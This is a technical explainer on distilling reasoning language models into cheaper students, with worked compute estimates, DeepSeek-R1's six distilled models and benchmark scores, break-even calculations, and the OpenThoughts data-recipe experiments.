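# Distilling reasoning models into cheaper ones: how far inference compute can be turned back into training gains

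## Why reasoning is expensive and how distillation could make it cheaper

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They did far better than earlier models on mathematics and science problems, but they cost more to run because they have to generate all those steps for every question. Distillation is one way to reduce this cost. A developer has an expensive model (the teacher) produce answers and trains a cheaper model (the student) to imitate them, hoping the student will do nearly as well.

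Whether distillation works matters a good deal, because much of the recent progress in AI has come from reasoning models, which cost more per answer. The research institute Epoch AI keeps an index that combines scores from many AI tests. Since September 2024, the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason.

### How developers make a reasoning model

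Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The computation uses the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the number of these active parameters largely determines the amount of computation per token.

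Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters to better predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce a much smaller set of example answers token by token. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. RL suits mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an answer is right.

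According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI used both of the later methods for o1. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces (the chain of thought and final answer for each problem) and then applied RL. Epoch AI guesses that the OpenAI reasoning models it looked at took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

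Models' outputs grew longer. In Epoch AI's tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switching on its "extended thinking" mode multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Some of this is plainly waste. For *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, the AI developer Nous Research asked a range of models questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" All of them answered correctly, but the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average.

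### What an answer costs

Researchers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb for estimating it come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running a model with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, with 2N for making a prediction and about 4N for the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6.

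An answer of L tokens therefore costs about 2 × N × L. Here are four imaginary models:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per answer | FLOP per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 billion | 500 | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Same size, with reasoning | 100 billion | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Smaller, equally long reasoning | 10 billion | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Same size, shorter reasoning | 100 billion | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

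Reasoning makes the large model 20 times as expensive per answer. Cutting either the parameters or the tokens by a factor of ten saves the same amount.

The 2N rule understates the compute needed for long texts because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates the new token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. In Kaplan and colleagues' full formula, the ratio of attention compute to the 2N term is the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it). For a model 4,096 wide, the two are equal at about 49,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues could safely drop the attention term because they worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, but a long chain of thought can run to tens of thousands.

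Memory access makes this worse, because the chip has to fetch stored data about earlier tokens every time it produces a new one. *Kinetics* (2025) accounts for both computation and memory access in models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and concludes that earlier work significantly overrated small models for this kind of task. The third row of the table is therefore somewhat optimistic. The fourth row doesn't have this problem, because shorter text also reduces the work of attention.

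### Two methods with one name

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. They train a student model to copy the teacher's full output probabilities, not just its top answer. A good image classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but still many times what it gives "carrot". Such ratios carry information about which things resemble each other.

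The difficulty is that numbers this small barely affect training. The remedy is to divide the teacher's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −4 for carrot. At the normal temperature of 1, BMW gets 99.97% of the probability and the other two get almost nothing. At a temperature of 5, the split is 79%, 16% and 5%, so the probabilities of the wrong answers are large enough for the student to learn from. The student is trained at the high temperature and then used at a temperature of 1.

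On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also trained on the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation, so the smaller network could learn about 3s only from the large network's probabilities on other digits. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

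Text is harder to handle this way. A student can match the teacher's probabilities one token at a time, but matching them over whole sentences would mean summing over an astronomical number of possible sentences. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, avoided that sum in machine translation by having the teacher translate every sentence in the training set, then training the student on those translations as if a person had written them. Their best student ran ten times as fast as the teacher with little loss in quality, even though the teacher's chosen translation held on average only 1.3% of its total probability for German and English.

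This second method is supervised fine-tuning on text that another model wrote. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, describes it as a form of data augmentation. When people now talk about distilling a reasoning model, they usually mean this method. The teacher writes reasoning traces, the developer often discards those with wrong answers (rejection sampling), and the student trains on the rest. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made the small versions of its R1 model from written samples like these.

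Training on generated text became the more common method partly because it requires less access to the teacher. Companies that sell a model over the internet generally withhold its full probabilities. Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* that training on generated text is then the only option. Matching probabilities also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. With full access to the teacher, a developer can use a newer variant, on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token.

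The shared name causes confusion. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of distilled reasoning models to the teacher's "soft probability distribution", although DeepSeek's students trained on plain text. The word has also picked up a political sense. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, defines an "adversarial distillation attack" in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as an attempt to copy a model by querying it repeatedly.

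### Paying once or paying every time

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, and training compute is the computation used to change a model's parameters. Distillation uses both, because the teacher has to run to generate the data the student trains on. Whether the teacher's inference should count as training compute is disputed. Wani and colleagues add the two, so the total for D tokens of data is 2 × N(teacher) × D + 6 × N(student) × D.

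In the table's hypothetical example, the 100-billion-parameter teacher uses 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate a billion tokens of traces, and training the 10-billion-parameter student on them uses 6 × 10¹⁹, for a total of 2.6 × 10²⁰. Each answer from the student instead of the teacher saves 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so distillation starts to save compute overall after about 144,000 answers. If the developer has to discard three in every four traces, that figure rises to about 480,000. A service with a million daily users would reach it within a day, but someone with only 500 problems to solve would use less compute by running the teacher.

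Attieh and colleagues measured such break-even points for translation instead of reasoning, and in carbon emissions instead of FLOP. They distilled Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion. The student's lower emissions offset those from distillation after roughly 9 to 13 million tokens, not counting the emissions from training the teacher.

Their other experiments, on small purpose-built translation models, show how much such figures can vary. When the hardware processed many sentences at once, as commercial services do, the break-even point was between 285 million and 3.75 billion tokens. Batching makes the teacher cheaper per token too, so each token the student handles saves less. A FLOP count doesn't include this effect, so the 144,000 answers above are a rough guide at best.

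The one-off compute needed for a distilled model also depends on whether pre-training is counted. Wani and colleagues calculate that making a distilled model with 8 billion parameters takes over 2,000 times less compute than training the ordinary Qwen3-8B (about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP against 1.7 × 10²⁴). But their distilled model is Qwen3-8B with some further training, so distillation upgraded an existing model with about 0.05% more compute, and the pre-training still had to be done first.

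The estimate is also rough. It is too low in assuming 750 tokens per training sample, which is short for a reasoning trace, and too high in counting all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, since only a fraction are active for any token.

The possible savings depend on how heavily people use the model. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a model with 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. He finds that running it takes more total compute than pre-training it after about 10 billion answers. He leaves out the factors of 2 for inference and 6 for training, and including them raises the crossover to 30 billion answers. If each answer instead uses 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the crossover falls to 3 billion. According to Ord, commercial frontier models apparently tend to pass this point, though he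 and Epoch AI disagree about how long high running costs last.

### Three routes

Distillation can reduce the compute needed for an answer by having a student model with fewer active parameters produce it. The small R1 models, for example, still write a long chain of thought, but each token takes less compute.

Distillation can also shorten the chain of thought. In this case, the student may be as large as the teacher, or even the same model after further training. It trains to produce the answer that the teacher reached after long reasoning, but with less reasoning or none.

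The remaining route aims for more capable models rather than cheaper answers. A developer runs a model with heavy inference compute, trains the next model on the results, and then runs that model with heavy inference compute too, so each round starts from a higher level. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Ord thinks language models might too, but he calls it "not at all clear" that the process would work for them.

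All of this assumes that training can build the gains from long reasoning into a model's parameters. Early evidence suggests that it can, in part. Epoch AI estimates that, on a few mathematics and science tests, the step to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, with a plausible range from no increase to a hundredfold one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning training and the longer chains of thought contributed about equally, so a substantial part of the gain remained with extended thinking switched off.

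That split is uncertain because Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens, so some of the "stored" gain still came from longer output. The part of the gain that was not stored appeared only when the model generated the extra tokens, which it had to do for every question. How much of the gain from heavy inference can be stored in a model's parameters?

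## DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning. Far stronger models have come out since, but R1 is still a useful case because *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the recipe, the test scores, part of the cost and a comparison of distillation with RL on a model of the same size. Those numbers are enough to estimate how much of R1's ability reached the smaller models and how soon distillation recovered its cost.

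### How DeepSeek made the training data

R1 started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek first applied RL to this model without showing it any example answers. Its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, this time fine-tuning it on a few thousand tidied-up traces before applying RL.

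DeepSeek used the model from the second attempt, which Guo and colleagues call Dev2, to write the reasoning data. Dev2 answered each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. A program checked many of the answers by rule, and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, compared others with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This rejection sampling left about 600,000 reasoning traces.

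Another 200,000 or so samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek took many of these from the data it had used to fine-tune V3, and for some of them V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer. The full set looks like this:

| Subject | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
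| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

That comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. The general samples make up more than a fifth of the set but only 6% of the text, because they are much shorter.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models on the whole set, going through it two or three times. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. The two smallest were versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. DeepSeek did not apply RL to the released distilled models.

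Guo and colleagues describe only fine-tuning the students on written samples, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, gives the same account. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) claims in a footnote that the students had access to the teacher's full output probabilities. Copying those probabilities would have been awkward, because Qwen and Llama models don't share DeepSeek's vocabulary.

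Strictly speaking, the students learned from Dev2, since R1 didn't exist yet when DeepSeek made the data. People usually describe them as learning from R1, as Guo and colleagues do in places. DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3-Base on the same 800,000 samples to make Dev3, then produced R1 with a last round of RL on Dev3. Dev3 is therefore a sort of seventh student, trained on the same data as the other six but as large as the teacher.

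### How much ability survived

Guo and colleagues tested the students on AIME 2024 and four other benchmarks. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. LiveCodeBench contains problems from programming contests. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, the students' ratings ranged from 954 to 1,691, compared with 2,029 for R1. For the other four benchmarks, the table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over repeated attempts at each problem (64 for AIME and GPQA).

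| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37B | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Dev3 (full-size student) | 37B | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
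| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no long reasoning) | 37B | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 |

Dev3 came within two points of R1 on all four tests in the table, with no RL after the fine-tuning. The last round of RL then raised its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to R1's 2,029. On AIME, Dev3 scored 78.1%, compared with 74.0% for Dev2, which had written the reasoning traces Dev3 was trained on. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap is little more than one problem, but it suggests that imitation loses almost nothing when the student is as large as the teacher. The losses further down the table probably come from the students' smaller size and weaker pre-training rather than from imitation.

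Those losses look larger on some tests than on others. The 7B student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH-500, 70% on AIME and 57% on LiveCodeBench. MATH-500 is the least informative of these, because V3 gets 90.2% on it without long reasoning. V3 isn't a pure baseline either, since DeepSeek had trained it partly on an earlier R1 model's outputs. On GPQA, which needs a lot of scientific knowledge, the 7B student scored ten points less than V3. Long chains of thought apparently couldn't make up for facts the smaller model had never learned. The 1.5B student scored 33.8% on the same test, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

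The choice of starting model also mattered. The 70B Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than the 32B Qwen student, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

All of these tests cover mathematics, science and programming, so they can't show whether the students lost ability elsewhere. The smallest ones may have. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on mathematics data from a single teacher, once with its reasoning traces and once with only its short answers. On general open-ended tasks, the 1.5B model trained on traces scored 38.3%, while the one trained on short answers scored 50.8%. At 14B the difference was 1.6 points. DeepSeek's training data included general samples, which may have limited any loss.

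Epoch AI draws a similar distinction between narrow and broad ability. Distilling R1 saved several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute judging by MATH-500 alone, but only a factor of a few judging by GPQA. Epoch AI finds this variation suspicious, and the author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities.

The students may also have seen some test problems before. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this can't catch paraphrases. DeepSeek also didn't control what data Alibaba and Meta had used for pre-training. R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which appeared after its training, so at least the teacher's ability was mostly real. Guo and colleagues don't report a comparable score for the students.

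### Would reinforcement learning have done as well?

DeepSeek also tested whether RL could teach small models to reason without a teacher, as it had taught V3-Base. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point of the 32B student, with RL on mathematics, programming and science problems for over 10,000 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.

The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME, against 47.0% for the RL model. It also scored higher on LiveCodeBench (57.2% against 40.2%), GPQA (62.1% against 55.0%) and MATH-500 (94.3% against 91.6%). The RL run doesn't seem to have gone badly wrong, because its model matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own early reasoning model of the same size.

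RL probably also used more compute than distillation. Ten thousand steps with 512 attempts each make 5.1 million attempts. DeepSeek doesn't report their average length, but at 5,000 tokens each, generating them and training on them would take about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Distilling the 32B model took an estimated 2.3 to 5.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, as worked out below.

A likely reason for the difference is that RL can only reinforce solutions a model already finds occasionally, while a student that copies a stronger model can learn approaches it would almost never have tried. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this by allowing a model many attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. R1's 7B student solved clearly more problems than the Qwen model it started from, however many attempts they got. RL did not take a model beyond what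 its base model could solve with enough attempts. The comparison covers only one distilled model, but it fits DeepSeek's result.

RL was harder on still smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7B and a 16B model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B worked, reaching 22.3%. The distilled 7B model scored 55.5%, though part of that lead may come from its newer starting model.

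The two models in DeepSeek's experiment differed in more than training method. The distilled model trained on over 600,000 reasoning traces, including some for problems that no simple rule could check, while the RL model learned only from its own attempts. DeepSeek also reports only one RL run at this size, and a better recipe might have narrowed the gap.

DeepSeek also didn't try to maximize its students' performance. Guo and colleagues write that adding RL after the fine-tuning "could substantially boost model performance" but leave that to other researchers. They did apply RL to the 7B student, but only to test the effect of a reward for keeping to one language. The 72.6% is therefore best read as what imitation alone can do for a 32B model, and such a model might score higher with both methods.

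The largest omission is the cost of training the teacher. DeepSeek spent 101,000 hours of chip time on the first RL model, 41,000 on R1 and 5,000 on creating the fine-tuning data. At a rental price of $2 an hour, Guo and colleagues put the total at $294,000, excluding the pre-training of V3-Base. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including pre-training, which is roughly a thousand times as much as distilling the 32B student. Neither figure accounts for anything DeepSeek's models may have learned from American ones, as US developers allege. Distillation was the cheaper way to get a good 32B model once R1 existed, but if DeepSeek had wanted only a 32B model, it would have had to train a far larger one first to distill from.

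### When distillation pays for itself

Suppose the developer keeps D tokens of training data. The teacher has N_T active parameters and the student N_S. For each sample the developer keeps, the teacher writes k samples, and the student goes through the data e times. By the rules of thumb from the previous section, the one-off costs in FLOP are:

generation = 2 × k × N_T × D

training = 6 × e × N_S × D

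Each token that the student produces in place of the teacher saves 2 × (N_T − N_S). Dividing the one-off costs by this saving gives the number of tokens the student has to serve before distillation breaks even:

break-even tokens = D × (k × N_T + 3 × e × N_S) / (N_T − N_S)

In the simplest case, no samples are discarded and the student trains on the data once, so k and e are both 1. With D at 4.31 billion tokens and R1's 37 billion active parameters, the 7B student breaks even after 4.31 × (37 + 21) / 30, or about 8 billion tokens. The 32B student breaks even after 4.31 × (37 + 96) / 5, or about 115 billion.

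The 32B student does so badly because R1 activates only 37 billion parameters per token, so replacing it with a 32B model that uses all of its parameters saves just 14% of the computation. Because the saving is so small, the break-even point is very sensitive to rounding. Qwen2.5-32B has about 32.5 billion parameters, and using that figure instead of 32 billion raises the break-even point to 129 billion tokens. The 70B student never breaks even because it needs nearly twice as much computation per token as R1.

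The 32B student does need less memory than R1. The hardware has to hold all 671 billion of R1's parameters, not just the active ones, and DeepSeek's instructions for running R1 specify 16 Nvidia H800 chips. The 32B student takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

The price of running R1 can depend more on memory than on FLOP. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a cost of $0.34 per million tokens when each user receives 50 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* puts the same cost at $4.38 on the H100, which calculates equally fast but has less memory. Software differences may explain part of this gap. It also depends on the speed users demand, since the H200's highest measured output per chip was only about twice the H100's. So a company that can spread R1 over many chips and users gains little from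 switching to the 32B student, while someone with one chip can run only the student.

### More realistic costs

DeepSeek made two or three passes through the data, so e should be 2 or 3. k is harder to determine because Guo and colleagues write only that they sampled "multiple responses" for each prompt.

The teacher's accuracy gives a rough lower limit on k. Dev2 got 74% of its AIME answers right, so on problems of that difficulty it would need about 1.4 samples for each correct one. Filtering for readability would raise this number. Wrong answers are also longer than right ones (1.5 to 2 times as long for Boizard and colleagues' student models), which raises k because it includes discarded tokens. About 2 seems a reasonable minimum.

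The 5,000 hours of chip time that DeepSeek spent creating the data limit how many tokens it could have generated for each one it kept. *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, by the cloud provider Atlas Cloud, reproduces DeepSeek's operating figures from February 2025, when each H800 server generated about 14,800 tokens a second. A server has eight chips, so 5,000 chip-hours are 625 server-hours, enough to generate 33 billion tokens, or just under eight times the 4.3 billion DeepSeek kept. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens a second on servers with H100 chips, which would raise the limit to about 12 times. Eight is the better guess for a maximum, because DeepSeek used H800s and may not yet have tuned its software so well when it made the data.

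This table gives break-even points in billions of tokens for the simple case and for both ends of the realistic range:

| Student | k = 1, e = 1 | k = 2, e = 2 | k = 8, e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 5 | 10 | 38 |
| Qwen-7B | 8 | 17 | 52 |
| Llama-8B | 9 | 18 | 55 |
| Qwen-14B | 15 | 30 | 79 |
| Qwen-32B | 115 | 229 | 503 |
| Llama-70B | never | never | never |

Even the larger figures are small for a popular service. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models together generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours. At that rate the 7B student would break even within eight hours on the least favourable assumptions, and the 32B student in three days. A small company could take much longer. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on 2024 mathematics competitions, so 52 billion tokens would cover about 6 million such problems.

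The table counts the full compute for generating the data against each student. But DeepSeek used one set of samples for all six, and it had needed the same samples for R1 anyway. For DeepSeek, then, the data took no extra compute, and each student's inference savings only have to make up for the compute used to train it. With three training passes, that takes the 7B student 9 billion tokens and the 32B student about 250 billion. People who download the finished models do neither the generation nor the training, so they save compute from the first token.

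All of this assumes that a student writes as many tokens as its teacher. The students still rely on long reasoning, more so than R1 does. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) made R1 and three of its students skip their reasoning by inserting a sentence in which the model appears to have finished thinking. Reasoning raised the students' accuracy on MATH-500 by about 10% and R1's by about 5%.

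### The cost of a correct answer

A cheap answer is worth little if it's wrong. If a model gives correct answers with probability p and uses L tokens per attempt, it spends 2 × N × L / p FLOP for each correct answer. The next table gives this cost for each student as a percentage of R1's, assuming equally long answers:

| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
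| Qwen-1.5B | 11% | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| Qwen-7B | 27% | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| Llama-8B | 34% | 24% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen-14B | 43% | 39% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen-32B | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-70B | 216% | 195% | 207% | 217% |

The 32B student's small advantage in computation per token mostly disappears when computation is measured per correct answer. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, it uses as much as R1, or slightly more when calculated with its exact parameter count. The 7B student uses 19% of R1's computation per token but 27% per correct AIME answer.

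The break-even formula changes accordingly. The one-off cost stays the same, but the saving is now the difference between the two models' costs per correct answer:

break-even correct answers = D × (k × N_T + 3 × e × N_S) / (L × (N_T/p_T − N_S/p_S))

With L = 8,793 tokens and the AIME scores as inputs, the 7B student breaks even after 1.7 to 5.2 million correct answers, depending on k and e, and the 32B student after 57 to 125 million.

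Assuming that all models write answers of equal length understates the relative inference compute of the weaker ones, because they give more wrong answers and wrong answers tend to be longer. Guo and colleagues report no token counts for the distilled models, but the ratios from Boizard and colleagues allow a rough correction. If wrong answers are 1.5 times as long as right ones for most models and twice as long for the 1.5B model, its relative inference compute on AIME rises from 11% to 17%. The 7B model's rises from 27% to 30%, and the 32B model's from 95% to 98%.

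A more serious problem is that dividing by p counts a wrong answer only as a delay. This assumes that the user can recognise the mistake and that another attempt might succeed. These assumptions fail when the student lacks the necessary knowledge or when nobody can check the answer. By this measure the 1.5B student ranks first on every test, even though it gets fewer than one in three AIME answers right.

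Majority voting can improve accuracy without a checker. With 64 answers per problem, the 7B student reached 83.3% on AIME, better than a single answer from R1. But generating 64 answers with the 7B model takes about 12 times as much computation as generating one with R1, which more than cancels the saving from distillation.

Where a program can check the answers, a service could do better by trying the 7B student first and passing only its failures to R1. On AIME, the student would succeed on 55.5% of attempts, so the average compute per token of answer length would be equivalent to 7 + 0.445 × 37, or about 23.5 billion active parameters. That is 63% of the compute R1 uses alone, and accuracy could rise but not fall.

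A larger model that answers briefly is an alternative to a small model that reasons at length. In Boizard and colleagues' main experiment, with a general training set, a 3B student trained on reasoning traces scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, while a 14B student trained on the same teacher's short answers scored 53.6%. But reasoning made answers at least seven times as long, so the 3B model would use about 50% more computation per answer than the 14B one. Larger models trained on short answers also usually did better for the same amount of training compute. Reasoning traces were worth the extra computation mainly on open-ended tasks, and only in students with 7 billion parameters or more. By that standard, R1's 1.5B student is a doubtful use of compute, while its 7B to 14B students are much easier to justify.

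Generation and training both use compute in proportion to D, so the size of the training set matters as much as the size of the student. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples because it was also training R1 on them, and it didn't test whether the students needed that many. If a hundredth of the data had worked as well, the 7B student would have broken even after a few hundred million tokens at most.

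## OpenThoughts and s1: how much teacher output a student needs

Other researchers soon tried training sets both smaller and larger than DeepSeek's. In OpenThoughts, a collaboration between universities and companies, students kept improving as the training set grew to 1.2 million examples. The s1 paper reported a large improvement from only 1,000 examples. These seemingly conflicting results both make sense if a student learns something different from the first thousand traces than from the next million.

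### The OpenThoughts experiments

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a set of reasoning traces. For each experiment, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. They worked through six steps of building the set in order, generally keeping the option with the best average score at each step. R1 wrote the answers until the last step, when they compared it with other teachers.

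| Step | Options | Choice for the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Finding questions | 27 sources for code, 21 for mathematics, 14 for science | The best sources in each subject |
| Mixing sources | The top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | One or two per subject |
| Selecting questions | Difficulty ratings, answer length, text classifiers | Hard code questions; mathematics and science questions with long answers |
| Repeating questions | 1, 4 or 16 answers to each | 16 |
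| Selecting answers | Checks of correctness, length, language and more | No selection |
| Choosing a teacher | R1, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ-32B |

The choice of questions had some of the largest effects on scores. The best source of programming questions gave an average score of 38.8%, and the worst gave 21.6%. Combining two good code sources gave 41.3%, while spreading the same number of questions over sixteen sources gave 36.4%. In mathematics and code, picking hard questions, or ones with long answers, added 4 to 6 points over picking at random.

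Training on many teacher answers to the same question barely hurt the student's performance. In science, the student's average score stayed between 34.2% and 36.2% across all nine combinations of deduplication setting and number of answers per question (1, 4 or 16). Good questions are harder to find than answers, so it helps that 1.2 million examples require only about 75,000 questions when each has 16 answers.

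Removing wrong answers didn't help either. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and compared ways of choosing half of them. A student trained on a random half averaged 41.6%, and one trained on a half that a GPT model had checked for correctness averaged 40.0%. Training on all 63,200 gave 41.9%. Larger students may be more sensitive to errors, though. On an earlier OpenThoughts set, verification lowered a 7B student's score from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32B student's from 62.1% to 64.5%.

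If a developer can keep every answer the teacher generates, k in the previous section's formula falls to 1. DeepSeek's 7B student would then break even after 11 to 14 billion tokens instead of 17 to 52 billion.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1. A student trained on QwQ's answers to the mathematics questions averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for one trained on R1's. Guha and colleagues conclude that better models are not necessarily better teachers, but QwQ scored nearly as well as R1 on their full set of twelve tests, averaging 64.2% against R1's 65.3%, and beat it on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. R1's lead came mostly from science and one of the programming tests.

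### The finished 7B student

The final set, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, has 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 for code and 100,000 for science. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it to make OpenThinker3-7B. They also ran DeepSeek's 7B student through the same tests (all scores are percentages):

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
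| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 51.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 2.0 | 25.0 | 42.7 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, newer problems | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | 33.9 | 50.4 | 72.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 24.0 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

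The gain on GPQA is probably much smaller than it looks. DeepSeek reported 49.1% for its student on that test, and Guha and colleagues got 48.8% when they averaged 43 runs for a different experiment. Using the 48.8% figure reduces OpenThinker3-7B's lead on GPQA from 20.5 points to about 5, and its average lead over the twelve tests from 12.4 points to about 11.

The remaining lead seems real, because Guha and colleagues set aside AIME 2025, HMMT, the newer LiveCodeBench problems and Humanity's Last Exam until they had finished designing the data set, and OpenThinker3-7B won clearly on the first three. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because DeepSeek started from a mathematics-specialised model and used a different teacher.

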